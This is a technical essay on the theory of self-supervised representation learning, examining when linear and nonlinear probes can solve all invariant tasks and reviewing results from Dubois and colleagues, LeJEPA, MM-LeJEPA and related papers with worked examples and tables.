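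Suppose an encoder outputs $(s, c)$, which places the four figures at the corners of a square. A linear classifier can identify each figure by giving the one with shape $s'$ and colour $c'$ the score $s's + c'c$, which is 2 for the correct figure and at most 0 for the others. But Match gives opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, and the first section showed that no linear probe on $(s, c)$ can solve it. Of the 16 yes-or-no tasks on the four figures, linear probes can solve all but Match and its negation.

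Adding a third coordinate fixes this. Let $v$ be 1 for the red circle and 0 for the other figures. The score $4v - s - c - 1$ is then $+1$ for the two matching figures and $-1$ for the other two. The product $sc$ would also work as the third coordinate, and a probe could use it directly as the score.

Adding a third coordinate that always equals 1 does not help. The four vectors $(s, c, 1)$ span three dimensions, but the figures still form a square in one plane, so a linear probe still cannot predict Match. The dimension condition holds only if one counts dimensions after moving one of the representations to the origin, as the proof does. A linear probe can produce every yes-or-no labelling of $K$ points exactly when, after this shift, the other $K - 1$ points are linearly independent. For linear probes, predictability then follows from invariance and dimension. Dubois and colleagues keep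 it as a separate condition because it matters for nonlinear probes.

Invariance matters for learning from few labels. Suppose that repainting makes colour irrelevant but the encoder still outputs $(s, c)$. A probe for the Shape task is trained on three labelled figures, the red circle and both squares. The rule "circle if $s + c > 1$" fits all three but labels the blue circle a square. The general proof uses the same construction. If an equivalence class has several representations, a suitably chosen member of the class lies at an outer corner of the whole cloud of points. A flat boundary can separate that corner from all the other points, so a probe can fit the training examples perfectly and mislabel the rest of the class.

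This argument depends on judging an encoder by the worst probe that fits the data. The probe with the widest margin between the two groups has its boundary at $s = 0$ and labels the blue circle correctly. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would change if probes were chosen this way. Invariance is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every probe that fits the data, but a particular learning algorithm may do well without it.

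### How many labels a probe needs

With a sample-optimal encoder, one labelled example fixes the label of its whole equivalence class. The worst probe that fits the data can still be wrong on every class it has not seen. If the $K$ classes are equally frequent, the chance that $n$ random examples miss a given class is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n,$$

and this is also the expected worst-case error. With four labelled examples it is $0.75^4 = 0.316$ for the four plain figures and $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ for the repainted ones. On average, a learner needs 8.3 random examples to see all four figures and only three to see both shapes. With repainting, a single coordinate, $s$, is also enough.

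The drawback, again, is the loss of Colour and Match. Dubois and colleagues conclude that augmentations should be as strong as possible while preserving labels. This is good advice for someone who knows the tasks, but it doesn't help decide which labels to preserve.

They present the formula as the worst case over all distributions of inputs, which is not quite right. If circles make up a share $p$ of the repainted figures, the expected error after four examples is

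$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4,$$

which peaks at $1/12 \approx 0.083$ when one shape makes up about 21% of the figures. The proof relies on a function being concave, and it is not concave throughout when there are many labels and few classes. The figure of 0.316 for four classes is unaffected.

A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 closely matched the theory. Dubois and colleagues treated the ten image labels as the equivalence classes, used them to train encoders, and measured the lowest accuracy across ten yes-or-no tasks. Linear probes needed nine dimensions, and 99 when the researchers split each label into ten groups to make 100 classes. In both cases, one labelled example per class was enough for perfect accuracy. These tests reused the training images, so they test the theory under its own assumptions, but the same pattern appeared with a contrastive loss and unseen images.

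### From the theorem to a loss

If the equivalence classes were known, one could train the encoder together with a linear classifier that predicts $M(x)$:

$$\min_{f,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(w_{M(x)}^\top f(x))}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} \exp(w_m^\top f(x))}\right].$$

Here $w_m$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $m$. If the classes are equally frequent, all vectors have length 1 and there are at least $K - 1$ dimensions, every minimiser maps each class to a single point and spreads the points as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. For two classes these are opposite points, and for four they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, such as $(s, c, sc)$ divided by $\sqrt{3}$. Such an encoder meets all three conditions.

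In practice nobody knows $M$, so Dubois and colleagues derive two substitutes that need only augmented views. The contrastive one, CISSL, replaces the weight vector $w_{M(x)}$ with the output of a projection head $q$ on another view $\tilde{x}$. The similarity of a pair changes as follows:

$$\text{SimCLR: } q(f(\tilde{x}))^\top q(f(x)), \qquad \text{CISSL: } q(f(\tilde{x}))^\top f(x).$$

The four figures show why only one side should have a head. With SimCLR, the encoder could output the square $(s, c)$ and a nonlinear head could map it to a tetrahedron. This would minimize the loss, but a linear probe on the encoder's output would still fail at Match. With a one-sided head, the loss takes a dot product with $f(x)$ directly, as a linear probe does, so the encoder itself has to produce the tetrahedron. The published code has a linear layer on the other side, but a linear probe can absorb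 that layer into its weights.

The derivation assumes that a view reveals nothing about its original except the equivalence class. Two crops of one photograph violate this assumption unless each photograph is its own class, and the same problem arises with the hidden classes of Arora and colleagues.

The other substitute, DISSL, is a form of self-distillation. A teacher network assigns each input to one of many clusters, and a student, consisting of the encoder and a linear layer, learns to predict the assignment. The teacher's clusters equal the equivalence classes if it is certain about each input, assigns both views to the same cluster and never merges two classes. The loss has one term for each requirement on the teacher's clusters and one for the student, except that a single term covers certainty and agreement:

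$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{\pi},\, \text{uniform}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log \pi(m \mid \tilde{x}) + \log \sigma(m \mid x)\big].$$

The cluster $m$ is a draw from the teacher's distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$, $\sigma$ is the student's prediction, and $\bar{\pi}$ gives the share of inputs in each cluster. The KL term keeps the clusters equally full. This prevents more than collapse to a constant, which matters because an encoder with only two distinct outputs would also be useless for most tasks.

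Real training only approximates these requirements. In a run on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs, the teacher had 16,384 clusters. The entropy of its assignments corresponded to about 4,400 equally used clusters, and its uncertainty about a single image corresponded to a choice among about 25 equally likely clusters.

### The linear-probe results of 2022

On TinyImageNet, Dubois and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and added their recommendations one at a time. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after each addition.

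| Training | Contrastive | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (SimCLR or DINO) | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| New loss (CISSL or DISSL) | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| 2,048 output coordinates instead of 512 | 47.6% | 47.9% |
| 1,000 passes through the data instead of 300 | 48.7% | 49.2% |
| Stronger augmentations | 51.0% | 50.6% |

The one-sided head accounts for only 0.9 of the 6.1 points gained in contrastive training. The extra coordinates, which follow from the dimension condition, added 1.8. The baselines did not get the longer training or the stronger augmentations, so the full gain does not measure the effect of the loss alone. Width helps explain why larger networks do better. With DISSL, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 output coordinates beat a ResNet-18 with 512 by 3.2 points, and widening the ResNet-18's output to 2,048 closed 1.8 points of that gap.

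On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and 100 passes through the data, DISSL reached 68.9% accuracy, against 64.6% for SwAV, 65.1% for SimCLR and 67.7% for CISSL. The two new methods, DISSL and CISSL, had 8,192 output coordinates instead of the usual 2,048. With 2,048, DISSL reached 66.9%, so almost half of its lead over SwAV came from the wider representation. In longer runs with several crops per image, DISSL led by 74.0% to 73.5%, but fell to 73.0% with 2,048 coordinates. These results support the dimension condition more strongly than they support the new loss.

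DISSL also generally outperformed SwAV in linear probing on other datasets, for example by 62.2% to 58.2% on car models and by 77.9% to 75.5% on food, though SwAV was half a point ahead on Caltech101. The theorem covers these tasks only if the augmentations preserve their labels, which nobody checked.

### Exact invariance and shared views

The proofs assume a finite set of possible inputs, which is a mild assumption because a digital image can take only finitely many values. The difficulty is the number of equivalence classes. If no two of the 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set share a view, each is its own class, and the theorem requires more than a million dimensions.

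Exact equivalence can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when photographs share views. In the previous section's chain of dog and cat photographs, dogs and cats form two equivalence classes. If one cat wears the dogs' collar, a shared crop joins the two chains and makes all six photographs equivalent. The only tasks left then give every photograph the same label. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) calls such overlaps collisions and proposes that an encoder should be invariant only to augmentations that avoid them. It adds that the main obstacle in practice is near-collisions, which a yes-or-no definition does not catch.

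Johnson and colleagues treat invariance as a matter of degree, requiring only that a target's average squared difference between two views be at most $\varepsilon$. This is a mild requirement on the best guess of a label from one view. If the augmentation does not depend on the label, that difference is at most twice the guess's mean squared error. For example, if views of a figure show the wrong shape 5% of the time, the best guess of the shape is $0.9s$, where $s = \pm 1$ is the shape shown. Its mean squared error is 0.19 and its average squared difference is 0.31, below the bound of 0.38.

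The dimension condition is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$, where only functions with eigenvalue 1 matter. There are $K$ independent ones, one for each group of inputs that shared views connect, or $K - 1$ without the constant function. When $\varepsilon > 0$, an encoder with too few coordinates does not simply fail, because the error from the functions it drops is bounded. This handles the example of the cat with the collar, since one rare shared crop lowers an eigenvalue slightly instead of merging two classes. But the guarantee is only for the worst case over all sufficiently stable functions, and Johnson and colleagues assume finitely many inputs.

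### The worst case over tasks

Most tasks in $T$ are arbitrary divisions of the equivalence classes that nobody would ever want. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of yes-or-no labellings of $K$ points that a linear probe with $d$ coordinates can produce, which is at most

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{K-1}{i}.$$

For four points in a plane, this count is the 14 found above. For 10,000 classes and 2,048 coordinates, it is less than one in $10^{800}$ of all labellings. Linear probes on practical encoders therefore fail on almost every invariant task, yet they recognise most ImageNet photographs.

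The risk formula is just as pessimistic. With 1.28 million equivalence classes and 3,000 labelled photographs, it gives a worst-case error of 99.8%. A probe on the MSN encoder had an error of 37% with that many labels, three per ImageNet object category. A sample-optimal encoder may even be a poor choice for such tasks. In the simplex that minimises the ideal loss, all equivalence classes are equally far apart, so a label for one shark photograph would not help a probe classify another. The encoders that Dubois and colleagues trained placed great white sharks near tiger sharks, which the equivalence classes do not explain. Dubois and colleagues describe the restriction to meaningful tasks as an open problem and suspect that solving it requires considering the encoder's inductive biases.

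Balestriero and LeCun also plan for unknown tasks. Besides their result on regularised probes, they prove that an unregularised linear probe's fitted weights have the lowest total variance when the representation has equal variance in every direction. For example, the weights' total variance is 2.8 times as high when two coordinates have variances 1.8 and 0.2 as when both have variance 1. But an unregularised linear probe can undo any rescaling of the coordinates, so it makes the same predictions in both cases and the extra variance in its weights does no harm. The case for equal variance therefore rests on regularised probes and the worst task for them.

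*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* tests whether the recommended shape helps on a natural task. In a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, a vector's length is independent of its direction. Pulling views together works against this independence, because the loss is lower when images whose views disagree get shorter vectors. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear probe reached 78.9% accuracy with LeJEPA's original penalty and 80.0% with one that enforced the Gaussian shape more strictly. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when the penalty still controlled lengths and directions but let them depend on each other, so the best encoder did not have the shape that is ideal in the worst case.

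Another approach is to specify which tasks are likely. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) traces LeJEPA's Gaussian target to the assumption that tasks are equally likely to depend on any direction of the representation. For data that combine two modalities, it instead assumes tasks that link them, which changes the best distribution. Its analysis covers nearest-neighbour and kernel probes but not linear ones.

Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, put a probability distribution on the tasks themselves. They take a measure of similarity $k_{ij}$ between inputs $i$ and $j$ and assume that the two share a label with probability

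$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_{ij}/T}},$$

where $T$ here is a temperature. At $T = 1$, a pair with similarity 2 shares a label 88% of the time and a pair with similarity 0 half the time. Sensible groupings thus become more likely than arbitrary ones. An encoder's score on a task is the sum of its own similarities over all pairs that share a label, and the mean and variance of this score have simple formulas. On a subset of ImageNet, they agreed with the mean and variance of linear-probe accuracy across sampled tasks, without anyone having to train a probe.

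The formulas treat pairs of inputs as independent, so some of the "tasks" they average over are impossible. In such a task, inputs 1 and 3 can each share a label with input 2 but not with each other. The formulas also require a choice of similarities. Patel and Balestriero took theirs from an EfficientNet, an image classifier, and an EfficientNet then scored best among the models they compared, ahead of newer vision transformers. That ranking may reflect this choice of prior more than the quality of the encoders.

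## Nonlinear probes and the gap between necessary and sufficient conditions

A linear probe on $K$ equivalence classes needs $K-1$ dimensions because its boundaries are flat. A nonlinear probe can have curved boundaries, so it can work with fewer. If the probe may be any function, one dimension is enough, as long as different equivalence classes get different numbers. For example, an encoder that numbers the four figures 0, 1, 2 and 3 serves all 16 yes-or-no tasks, because a probe can look up the right label for each number.

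An unrestricted probe can also be perfect on raw pixels, so the existence of a perfect probe does not show whether pretraining helped. The number of labels a probe needs is more informative. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely pictures of each of four figures. If the encoder outputs the figure's number, one labelled picture of a figure determines the label of all 1,000. On raw pixels, an unrestricted probe can fit every labelled picture and be wrong about all the others. After 1,000 random labelled pictures, the worst such probe still has an expected error of 78%. Seeing every picture takes about 35,500 random examples on average, while seeing all four figures takes 8.3.

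Dubois and colleagues prove that invariance remains necessary for sample optimality with any probe class that includes the linear probes. The worst-case error for equally frequent classes also remains $(1-1/K)^n$, so by this standard a richer probe needs no extra labels. But every numbering of the classes is also equally good by this standard, even one that gives photographs of the same breed of dog unrelated numbers. This is because the analysis assumes worst-case error on every class the probe has not seen, so a more useful account has to restrict the probe.

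### Solving Match with two hidden units

No linear probe can solve the Match task from shape and colour, $(s, c)$. A small neural network can. Such a network computes a few hidden units, each of the form $\max(0, w \cdot z + b)$, and adds them up with weights. Two hidden units are enough here:

$$\max(0,\, s + c) + \max(0,\, -s - c) - 1 = |s + c| - 1.$$

The score is $+1$ for the red circle and the blue square and $-1$ for the other two figures. One hidden unit is not enough, because its output changes along only one direction and the boundary is still a straight line. Two hidden units can also reproduce any linear score $t$, since $\max(0, t) - \max(0, -t) = t$. A network with two hidden units can therefore solve all 16 tasks.

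If the encoder outputs only the numbers 0 to 3, the hardest task gives 0 and 2 one label and 1 and 3 the other. The score must change sign three times along the line. Three hidden units can do this:

$$1 - 2\max(0, x) + 4\max(0, x-1) - 4\max(0, x-2)$$

equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the four numbers. Two units cannot produce this pattern.

| Coordinates in the representation | Arrangement of the four figures | Hidden units a probe needs for all 16 tasks |
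|---|---|---|
| 3 | corners of a tetrahedron | none (a linear probe) |
| 2 | corners of a square | 2 |
| 1 | points on a line | 3 |

### VC dimension and memory capacity

Dubois and colleagues generalise this trade-off with two measures of how flexible a probe class is. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every yes-or-no labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, even if it cannot shatter every set of that size.

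Memory capacity is defined more strictly, as the largest number $N$ such that the class shatters every set of $N$ points in general position. General position rules out coincidences, such as three points of a plane lying on one line. Dubois and colleagues call this quantity Cover's 1-capacity, to distinguish it from Thomas Cover's original capacity, which requires the class to realize only half of the labellings. For a linear probe on 2,048 coordinates, the 1-capacity is 2,049 and Cover's original capacity is 4,098.

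Let $G_d$ be the probe class applied to representations with $d$ coordinates. The encoder must be invariant, and some probe in the class must be able to predict the equivalence class $M(x)$. The conditions on the dimension are then

$$\text{necessary: } \mathrm{VC}(G_d) \ge K, \qquad \text{sufficient: } \mathrm{Cap}_1(G_d) \ge K.$$

If the probe class has VC dimension below $K$, it cannot produce every labelling of the $K$ classes, however the encoder arranges them. If its capacity is at least $K$, it can produce every labelling of any arrangement in general position. When $K$ is above the capacity but no greater than the VC dimension, the outcome depends on where the encoder puts the classes. A richer probe class never needs more dimensions by either measure.

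For linear probes, both measures equal $d+1$, because a linear probe can produce every labelling of any $d+1$ points in general position, but there is no set of $d+2$ points for which it can do this. The necessary and sufficient conditions therefore agree on $d \ge K-1$. For unrestricted probes, both measures are infinite, so one coordinate is enough.

Networks generally fall between these cases. Both measures are easy to work out for a network whose hidden units compute squares, $(w \cdot z + b)^2$. With $d+1$ such units, the network can compute every quadratic function of the representation. In a plane, a quadratic function has six coefficients, and the VC dimension is 6. But if the encoder places six classes around a circle and a task gives them alternating labels, a quadratic probe fails, although no three of the points lie on a line. The score would have to change sign six times around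 the circle, but the probe's boundary is a conic, such as an ellipse or a pair of lines, and a conic crosses a circle at most four times. The circle is a relevant case because Dubois and colleagues assume representations of length 1 when they derive their losses.

The probe can produce every labelling of any five points in general position, so its capacity in the plane is 5. In $d$ coordinates, its VC dimension is $(d+1)(d+2)/2$, but its capacity is $2d+1$. To see that the capacity is at least $2d+1$, choose any one of $2d+1$ points in general position and split the others into two groups of $d$. Each group lies on a hyperplane that misses the chosen point. The product of the two hyperplanes' linear functions is a quadratic function that is zero at every point except the chosen one, and weighted sums of such functions produce any labelling. The capacity is no larger because, on the curve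 $(t, t^2, \dots, t^d)$, the probe's score is a polynomial of degree at most $2d$ in $t$. It changes sign at most $2d$ times, so the probe cannot give alternating labels to $2d+2$ points on the curve.

The number of coordinates that the encoder needs is then as follows.

| Equivalence classes | Linear probe | Squaring network, necessary | Squaring network, sufficient | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
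| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 13 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 44 | 500 | 1 |

With 1,000 classes, an encoder with 43 coordinates must fail on some task, while one with 500 coordinates in general position will not fail on any. Between those sizes, the number of coordinates alone does not determine whether an encoder will fail on some task. For other networks, both measures depend on the number of weights and layers, the width and the type of hidden unit. Dubois and colleagues refer to other work but give no values. Their appendix also reverses the inequality between the two dimensions for networks, which contradicts its own general statement.

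### Why trained hidden layers are harder

The gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions comes from stating them in terms of the representation's dimension. Dubois and colleagues also prove that an encoder is sample optimal if and only if it is invariant, it gives the $K$ classes different representations, and the probe class shatters those representations. But this condition nearly restates the goal, and checking it directly would mean trying all $2^K$ labellings.

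The dimension that the points span determines whether a linear probe can shatter them. A similar test works for the squaring network, because its probes are linear in the list of all squares and products of the coordinates. In the plane, six classes pass this test exactly when they do not all lie on one conic. The same reasoning works for any probe of the form $W^\top h(z)$ whose hidden layer $h$ is fixed in advance. The vectors $h(f(x))$, rather than the representations $f(x)$, must span $K-1$ dimensions.

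An ordinary network trains its hidden layer separately for each task. It may use one $h$ for Shape and another for Match, so there is no single set of vectors whose dimension determines whether the tasks can be solved. This is the main reason the linear theorem does not extend to nonlinear probes.

Such networks also violate the general theorem's assumption that the sum of two probes in the class is again in the class. The class fixes the number of $\max(0, \cdot)$ units, but adding two networks with 2,048 units each can require 4,096. If the class contained all such sums, the networks could grow without limit and solve every task from one coordinate. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear probes may violate the assumption. Without it, tasks with more than two labels would require versions of VC dimension and capacity that few people have studied. The conditions for yes-or-no tasks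 do not depend on the assumption.

### Matching the pretraining head to the probe

The theory leads to a practical rule even though the dimension conditions leave a gap. If a network will serve as the probe, pretraining should read the representation through a network of the same architecture. In the contrastive method CISSL, the similarity of two views changes from $q(f(\tilde{x}))^\top f(x)$ to

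$$q(f(\tilde{x}))^\top h(f(x)),$$

where $h$ has the form of the probe's hidden layers. SimCLR, which applies a nonlinear head on both sides, is close to this design. The work that its encoder can leave to the head is a problem for a linear probe, but not for a network probe that can do the same work.

Dubois and colleagues tested the rule on TinyImageNet with their self-distillation method DISSL. The network probe had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

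| Pretraining | Head in pretraining | Probe | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, 10 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | its own | network | 44.7% | 22.0% |
| DISSL | linear | linear | 45.9% | 25.3% |
| DISSL | linear | network | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| DISSL | network | network | 47.5% | 26.1% |

Replacing the linear probe with a network added half a point, and matching the head to the new probe added another 1.1 points. Runs varied by about 0.2 points, so the second gain is probably real. Dubois and colleagues gained more, two points, for linear probes by widening the representation. They found that widening helped less when both the head and the probe were networks, as the dimension conditions predict.

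The experiment also exposes a weakness of the worst-case analysis, which does not account for how the training procedure chooses among probes that fit the labels. On 512 coordinates, the network probe has about 5.7 million weights, more than 50 for each of the 100,000 labelled photographs. A probe of that size could fit the labels in a great many ways, most of them useless on new images. Yet even with ten labels per class it did slightly better than the linear probe, so the training procedure must favour fits that work on new images.

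### LeJEPA and the best distribution for unknown tasks

Balestriero and LeCun describe the isotropic Gaussian as the unique optimum for both linear and nonlinear probes, but their nonlinear theorem covers only two estimators, neither of which is a neural network. One, radius-based nearest neighbours, predicts the average label of all labelled examples within a distance $r_0$ of the new one. The other, a kernel estimator, averages the labels of all examples, with weights that depend on their distance from the new one.

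Both estimators make a systematic error, or bias, when the labelled examples are not spread evenly around the new one. Let $p$ be the density of the representations, $\eta(z)$ the expected label at the point $z$, and $d$ the number of coordinates. For a small radius, the bias of the nearest-neighbour estimator is approximately

$$\frac{r_0^2}{d+2}\left(\nabla \eta(z) \cdot \nabla \log p(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta \eta(z)\right).$$

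The product of the two gradients is large where the label and the density both change quickly in the same direction. The term $\Delta\eta$ measures the curvature of the label function. Suppose a single coordinate $z$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the label is $\eta(z) = z$, and the radius is 0.3. At $z = 2$, more neighbours lie towards 0 than away from it, so the estimator predicts about 1.94 instead of 2.

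Since the tasks are unknown, Balestriero and LeCun average over them. They assume that the gradient of the label function has mean zero and the same mean square, $\tau^2$, in every direction and at every point. The average squared bias is then approximately

$$\frac{r_0^4}{(d+2)^2}\left(\tau^2 J(p) + \text{a curvature term}\right), \qquad J(p) = \int \lVert \nabla \log p(z) \rVert^2\, p(z)\, dz.$$

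$J(p)$ is the Fisher information of the distribution, which measures how steeply its density changes. Among distributions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Gaussian has the smallest Fisher information, equal to the sum of the inverse variances along the principal directions. For a fixed total variance, that sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, so an isotropic Gaussian minimises $J(p)$. The same sum determines the total variance of an unregularised linear probe's weights. The exact shape of the distribution can matter little. For example, a logistic distribution has slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, but its Fisher information is only 10% higher.

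### How far the optimality theorem reaches

The published theorem leaves the curvature term in a remainder of the same order as the main term. The Gaussian is therefore optimal only if the curvature term does not depend on $p$, which holds if the average squared curvature of the tasks is the same everywhere. For the kernel estimator, Balestriero and LeCun bound the bias over all tasks with limited slope and curvature. The Gaussian minimises that bound, but this doesn't prove that it minimises the bias.

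The approximation also requires a radius small enough for the label function to look nearly straight within it, yet large enough to contain many labelled examples. These conditions are very hard to meet together in high dimensions. If examples follow a 64-dimensional isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, the chance that a random example lies within distance 1 of any given point is below one in $10^{45}$. No real set of labels meets both conditions, and most encoders have many more than 64 coordinates.

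A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes the label function $\eta$ on the representation space is independent of the encoder. Labels belong to inputs, so changing where the encoder maps those inputs also changes $\eta$. For example, the swirl that defeats linear probes on block-identified content maps a round Gaussian to the same Gaussian. The theorem therefore does not distinguish between encoders with and without the swirl, although the swirl can leave a nearest-neighbour probe with few useful neighbours. The prediction loss has to rule out the swirl, as in the result of Klindt and colleagues on LeJEPA. The theorem also compares only smooth densities that fill the whole space, so it does not rank the Gaussian against the uniform distribution on a sphere, which InfoNCE favours.

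### Changing the assumption about tasks

*MM-LeJEPA* keeps the argument and changes the assumption about tasks. It concerns an audio encoder and a video encoder whose outputs together form one representation. A dog's bark is both audible and visible, so a task that depends on it may read the same content from both halves. The gradients of such a task in the two halves are then linked. Let $\omega$ be the share of the mean squared gradient that comes from shared content. The second moment of the gradient changes from $\tau^2 I$ to

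$$W = \tau^2 \begin{pmatrix} I & \omega I \\ \omega I & I \end{pmatrix},$$

and the best distribution becomes a Gaussian in which matching audio and video coordinates have the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\omega}{1 + \sqrt{1 - \omega^2}}.$$

If $\omega = 0.8$, the correlation should be 0.5. If $\omega = 0$, the formula gives LeJEPA's isotropic target.

Nobody knows $\omega$ before pretraining, so *MM-LeJEPA* tried several correlations. It fitted an attention-based probe to the frozen encoders and tested it on VGGSound, a set of labelled video clips, and on a 20,000-clip version of AudioSet.

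| Target correlation | VGGSound, accuracy | AudioSet-20K, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeJEPA's target) | 42.9% | 31.6% |
| 0.4 | 49.7% | 39.1% |
| 0.8 | 50.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.99 | 48.7% | 37.6% |

The gain over the isotropic target is large, but it is weak evidence for the theory of tasks. Each view predicts only views of its own modality, so the target correlation is the only thing that links sound and picture. Another way of aligning them might have helped as much. By the formula, the best-performing correlation, 0.8, also implies that shared content accounts for 98% of the mean squared gradient, which seems high for tasks in general. In addition, the correlated Gaussian is the target for the 128 outputs of a projection head, while the probes use the encoder's 768 features, whose distribution the loss controls only indirectly.

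### LeJEPA's experiments

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments mostly use linear probes, so they don't test the theorem about nearest neighbours and kernels either. They mainly show that the method is stable. About 50 networks from eight architectural families, trained on ten ImageNet classes without changes to the method, reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy. Models with lower training loss also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 85%. Dividing the loss by a power of its one adjustable weight raised the correlation to nearly 99%. Someone without labels could therefore use the loss to choose between training runs, which is rarely possible with earlier joint-embedding predictive architectures.

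The evidence on transfer is more mixed. The table gives average accuracy over eight image datasets, using frozen encoders trained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Parameters | 1 label per class | 10 labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 million | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632 million | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with an improved training task, ViT-H | 632 million | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

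LeJEPA matched I-JEPA with a smaller network and a third of the training passes, which is a good result. The improved I-JEPA still did better at every number of labels, without any constraint on the shape of the distribution of its representations. If an isotropic Gaussian made probes much easier to fit, the benefit should be clearest with one label per class, but LeJEPA came last in that setting.

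### When the probe changes the ranking

Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, show how much a ranking of methods can depend on the probe. They pretrained the same small transformer with seven self-supervised methods on about 680,000 time series, then compared each encoder with a frozen, randomly initialised one that had the same kind of probe. One of the methods, based on diffusion, learns to restore corrupted segments of a series from the preceding ones. In forecasting, its encoder did worse than the random one when both used a linear probe, but with a shallow network as the probe it had the lowest error on roughly 90% of the datasets. The diffusion encoder had evidently kept useful information in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

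With a network probe instead of a linear one, pretrained encoders beat the random encoder more often in forecasting but less often in classification. In forecasting, they won 9 of 49 comparisons with a linear probe and 11 of 35 with a network. In classification, they won 29 of 63 with a linear probe and 25 of 63 with a network. A network probe makes better use of random features as well as pretrained ones, so it can either narrow or widen the advantage of pretraining.

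LeJEPA's target distribution is supposed to be best for unknown tasks, but LeJEPA never beat the random encoder in forecasting, a common kind of task. With a linear probe, it had the highest accuracy on five of the nine classification datasets. Major and colleagues suggest that its regulariser separates discrete classes well but discards the fine continuity that forecasting needs. LeJEPA also often collapsed in this study, and the researchers designed new views for it that smooth away small fluctuations or add noise to them. These views could also explain the result, because they may teach the encoder to ignore details that forecasting needs, whatever the shape of its output distribution.

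### Information that a probe can decode

One way to describe a representation without leaving out the probe is to measure how much of its information a given probe class can use. Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues did this in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let each probe $g$ output a probability for every label. The decodable information that a representation $Z$ carries about a balanced yes-or-no label $Y$ is

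$$I_G(Z \to Y) = 1 - \min_{g \in G}\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(Y \mid Z)\right],$$

in bits. The 1 is the loss of a probe that ignores $Z$ and always answers 50%. If $G$ contains every function, the result is the ordinary mutual information.

From $(s, c)$, a linear probe can decode 1 bit about Shape and 0 bits about Match. For Match, its best prediction is 50% for every figure. A linear classifier can be right about three of the four figures, but only by being confidently wrong about the fourth, which makes its average logarithmic loss higher than if it predicted 50% for all four. A network with two hidden units can decode the full bit about Match.

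Adding the product $sc$ to the representation raises the linear probe's decodable information about Match from 0 to 1 bit, although $sc$ contains no information that $(s, c)$ does not. Processing the data can increase decodable information but never ordinary mutual information, so decodable information can measure the benefit of an encoder that only rearranges what the input already contains.

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to find good representations for a known label. The probe class should be able to decode as much as possible about the label from the representation, and as little as possible that distinguishes inputs with the same label. This requires labels during training. The later work on equivalence classes replaces the label with $M(x)$, which stands for all invariant tasks at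 once.

### What a full characterisation would have to specify

A full characterisation would have to fix how a probe is chosen as well as which probes are available. Let $A$ be the fitting rule, which turns $n$ labelled examples $D$ and an encoder $f$ into a probe from the class $G$. Let $Q$ be a distribution over tasks. The quantity to minimise is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathrm{err}_t\big(A(D, f)\big)\right],$$

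or the same expression with the worst task in place of the average. The theorem would then state a condition on $f$ that holds exactly when $R(f)$ is as small as possible, and that somebody could check without trying every task. The existing results make very different choices.

| Result | Probes | How the probe is chosen | Tasks | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | linear, or a class closed under addition | the worst one that fits | the worst invariant task | any number |
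| Balestriero and LeCun, nearest neighbours | averages within a small radius | a fixed formula | average, all directions alike | very many |
| Balestriero and LeCun, kernels | distance-weighted averages | a fixed formula | the worst with limited slope and curvature | very many |
| *MM-LeJEPA* | the same two estimators | a fixed formula | average, audio and video linked | very many |

None of the rows describes the kind of nonlinear probe people commonly use, a network fitted by gradient descent to a modest number of labels. A theorem about such a probe would have to account for the network's width and depth, which determine the possible labellings, and the training procedure, which determines which of the many possible fits the network reaches. The condition on the encoder would also have to concern the positions of the classes as well as the number of coordinates, as the six classes on a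 circle show.

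## New environments: conditions that protect any probe trained in one of them

The conditions so far apply to probes used on the same kind of inputs they were trained on. A probe trained on photographs may fail on sketches, even with unlimited labelled photographs, because two probes can agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) identifies which encoders prevent this.

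### The worst of the best probes

Fix one task, and let $G^*_e$ be the set of probes with the lowest possible error in environment $e$. The risk of an encoder $f$ is

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(e,\,e')}\left[\,\max_{g \in G^*_e} \mathrm{err}_{e'}(g)\right].$$

We fit a probe, which may be any function, in environment $e$ with unlimited labelled data and use it in environment $e'$. If several probes are equally good in $e$, we use the risk of the one that does worst in $e'$. We then average this risk over every pair of environments.

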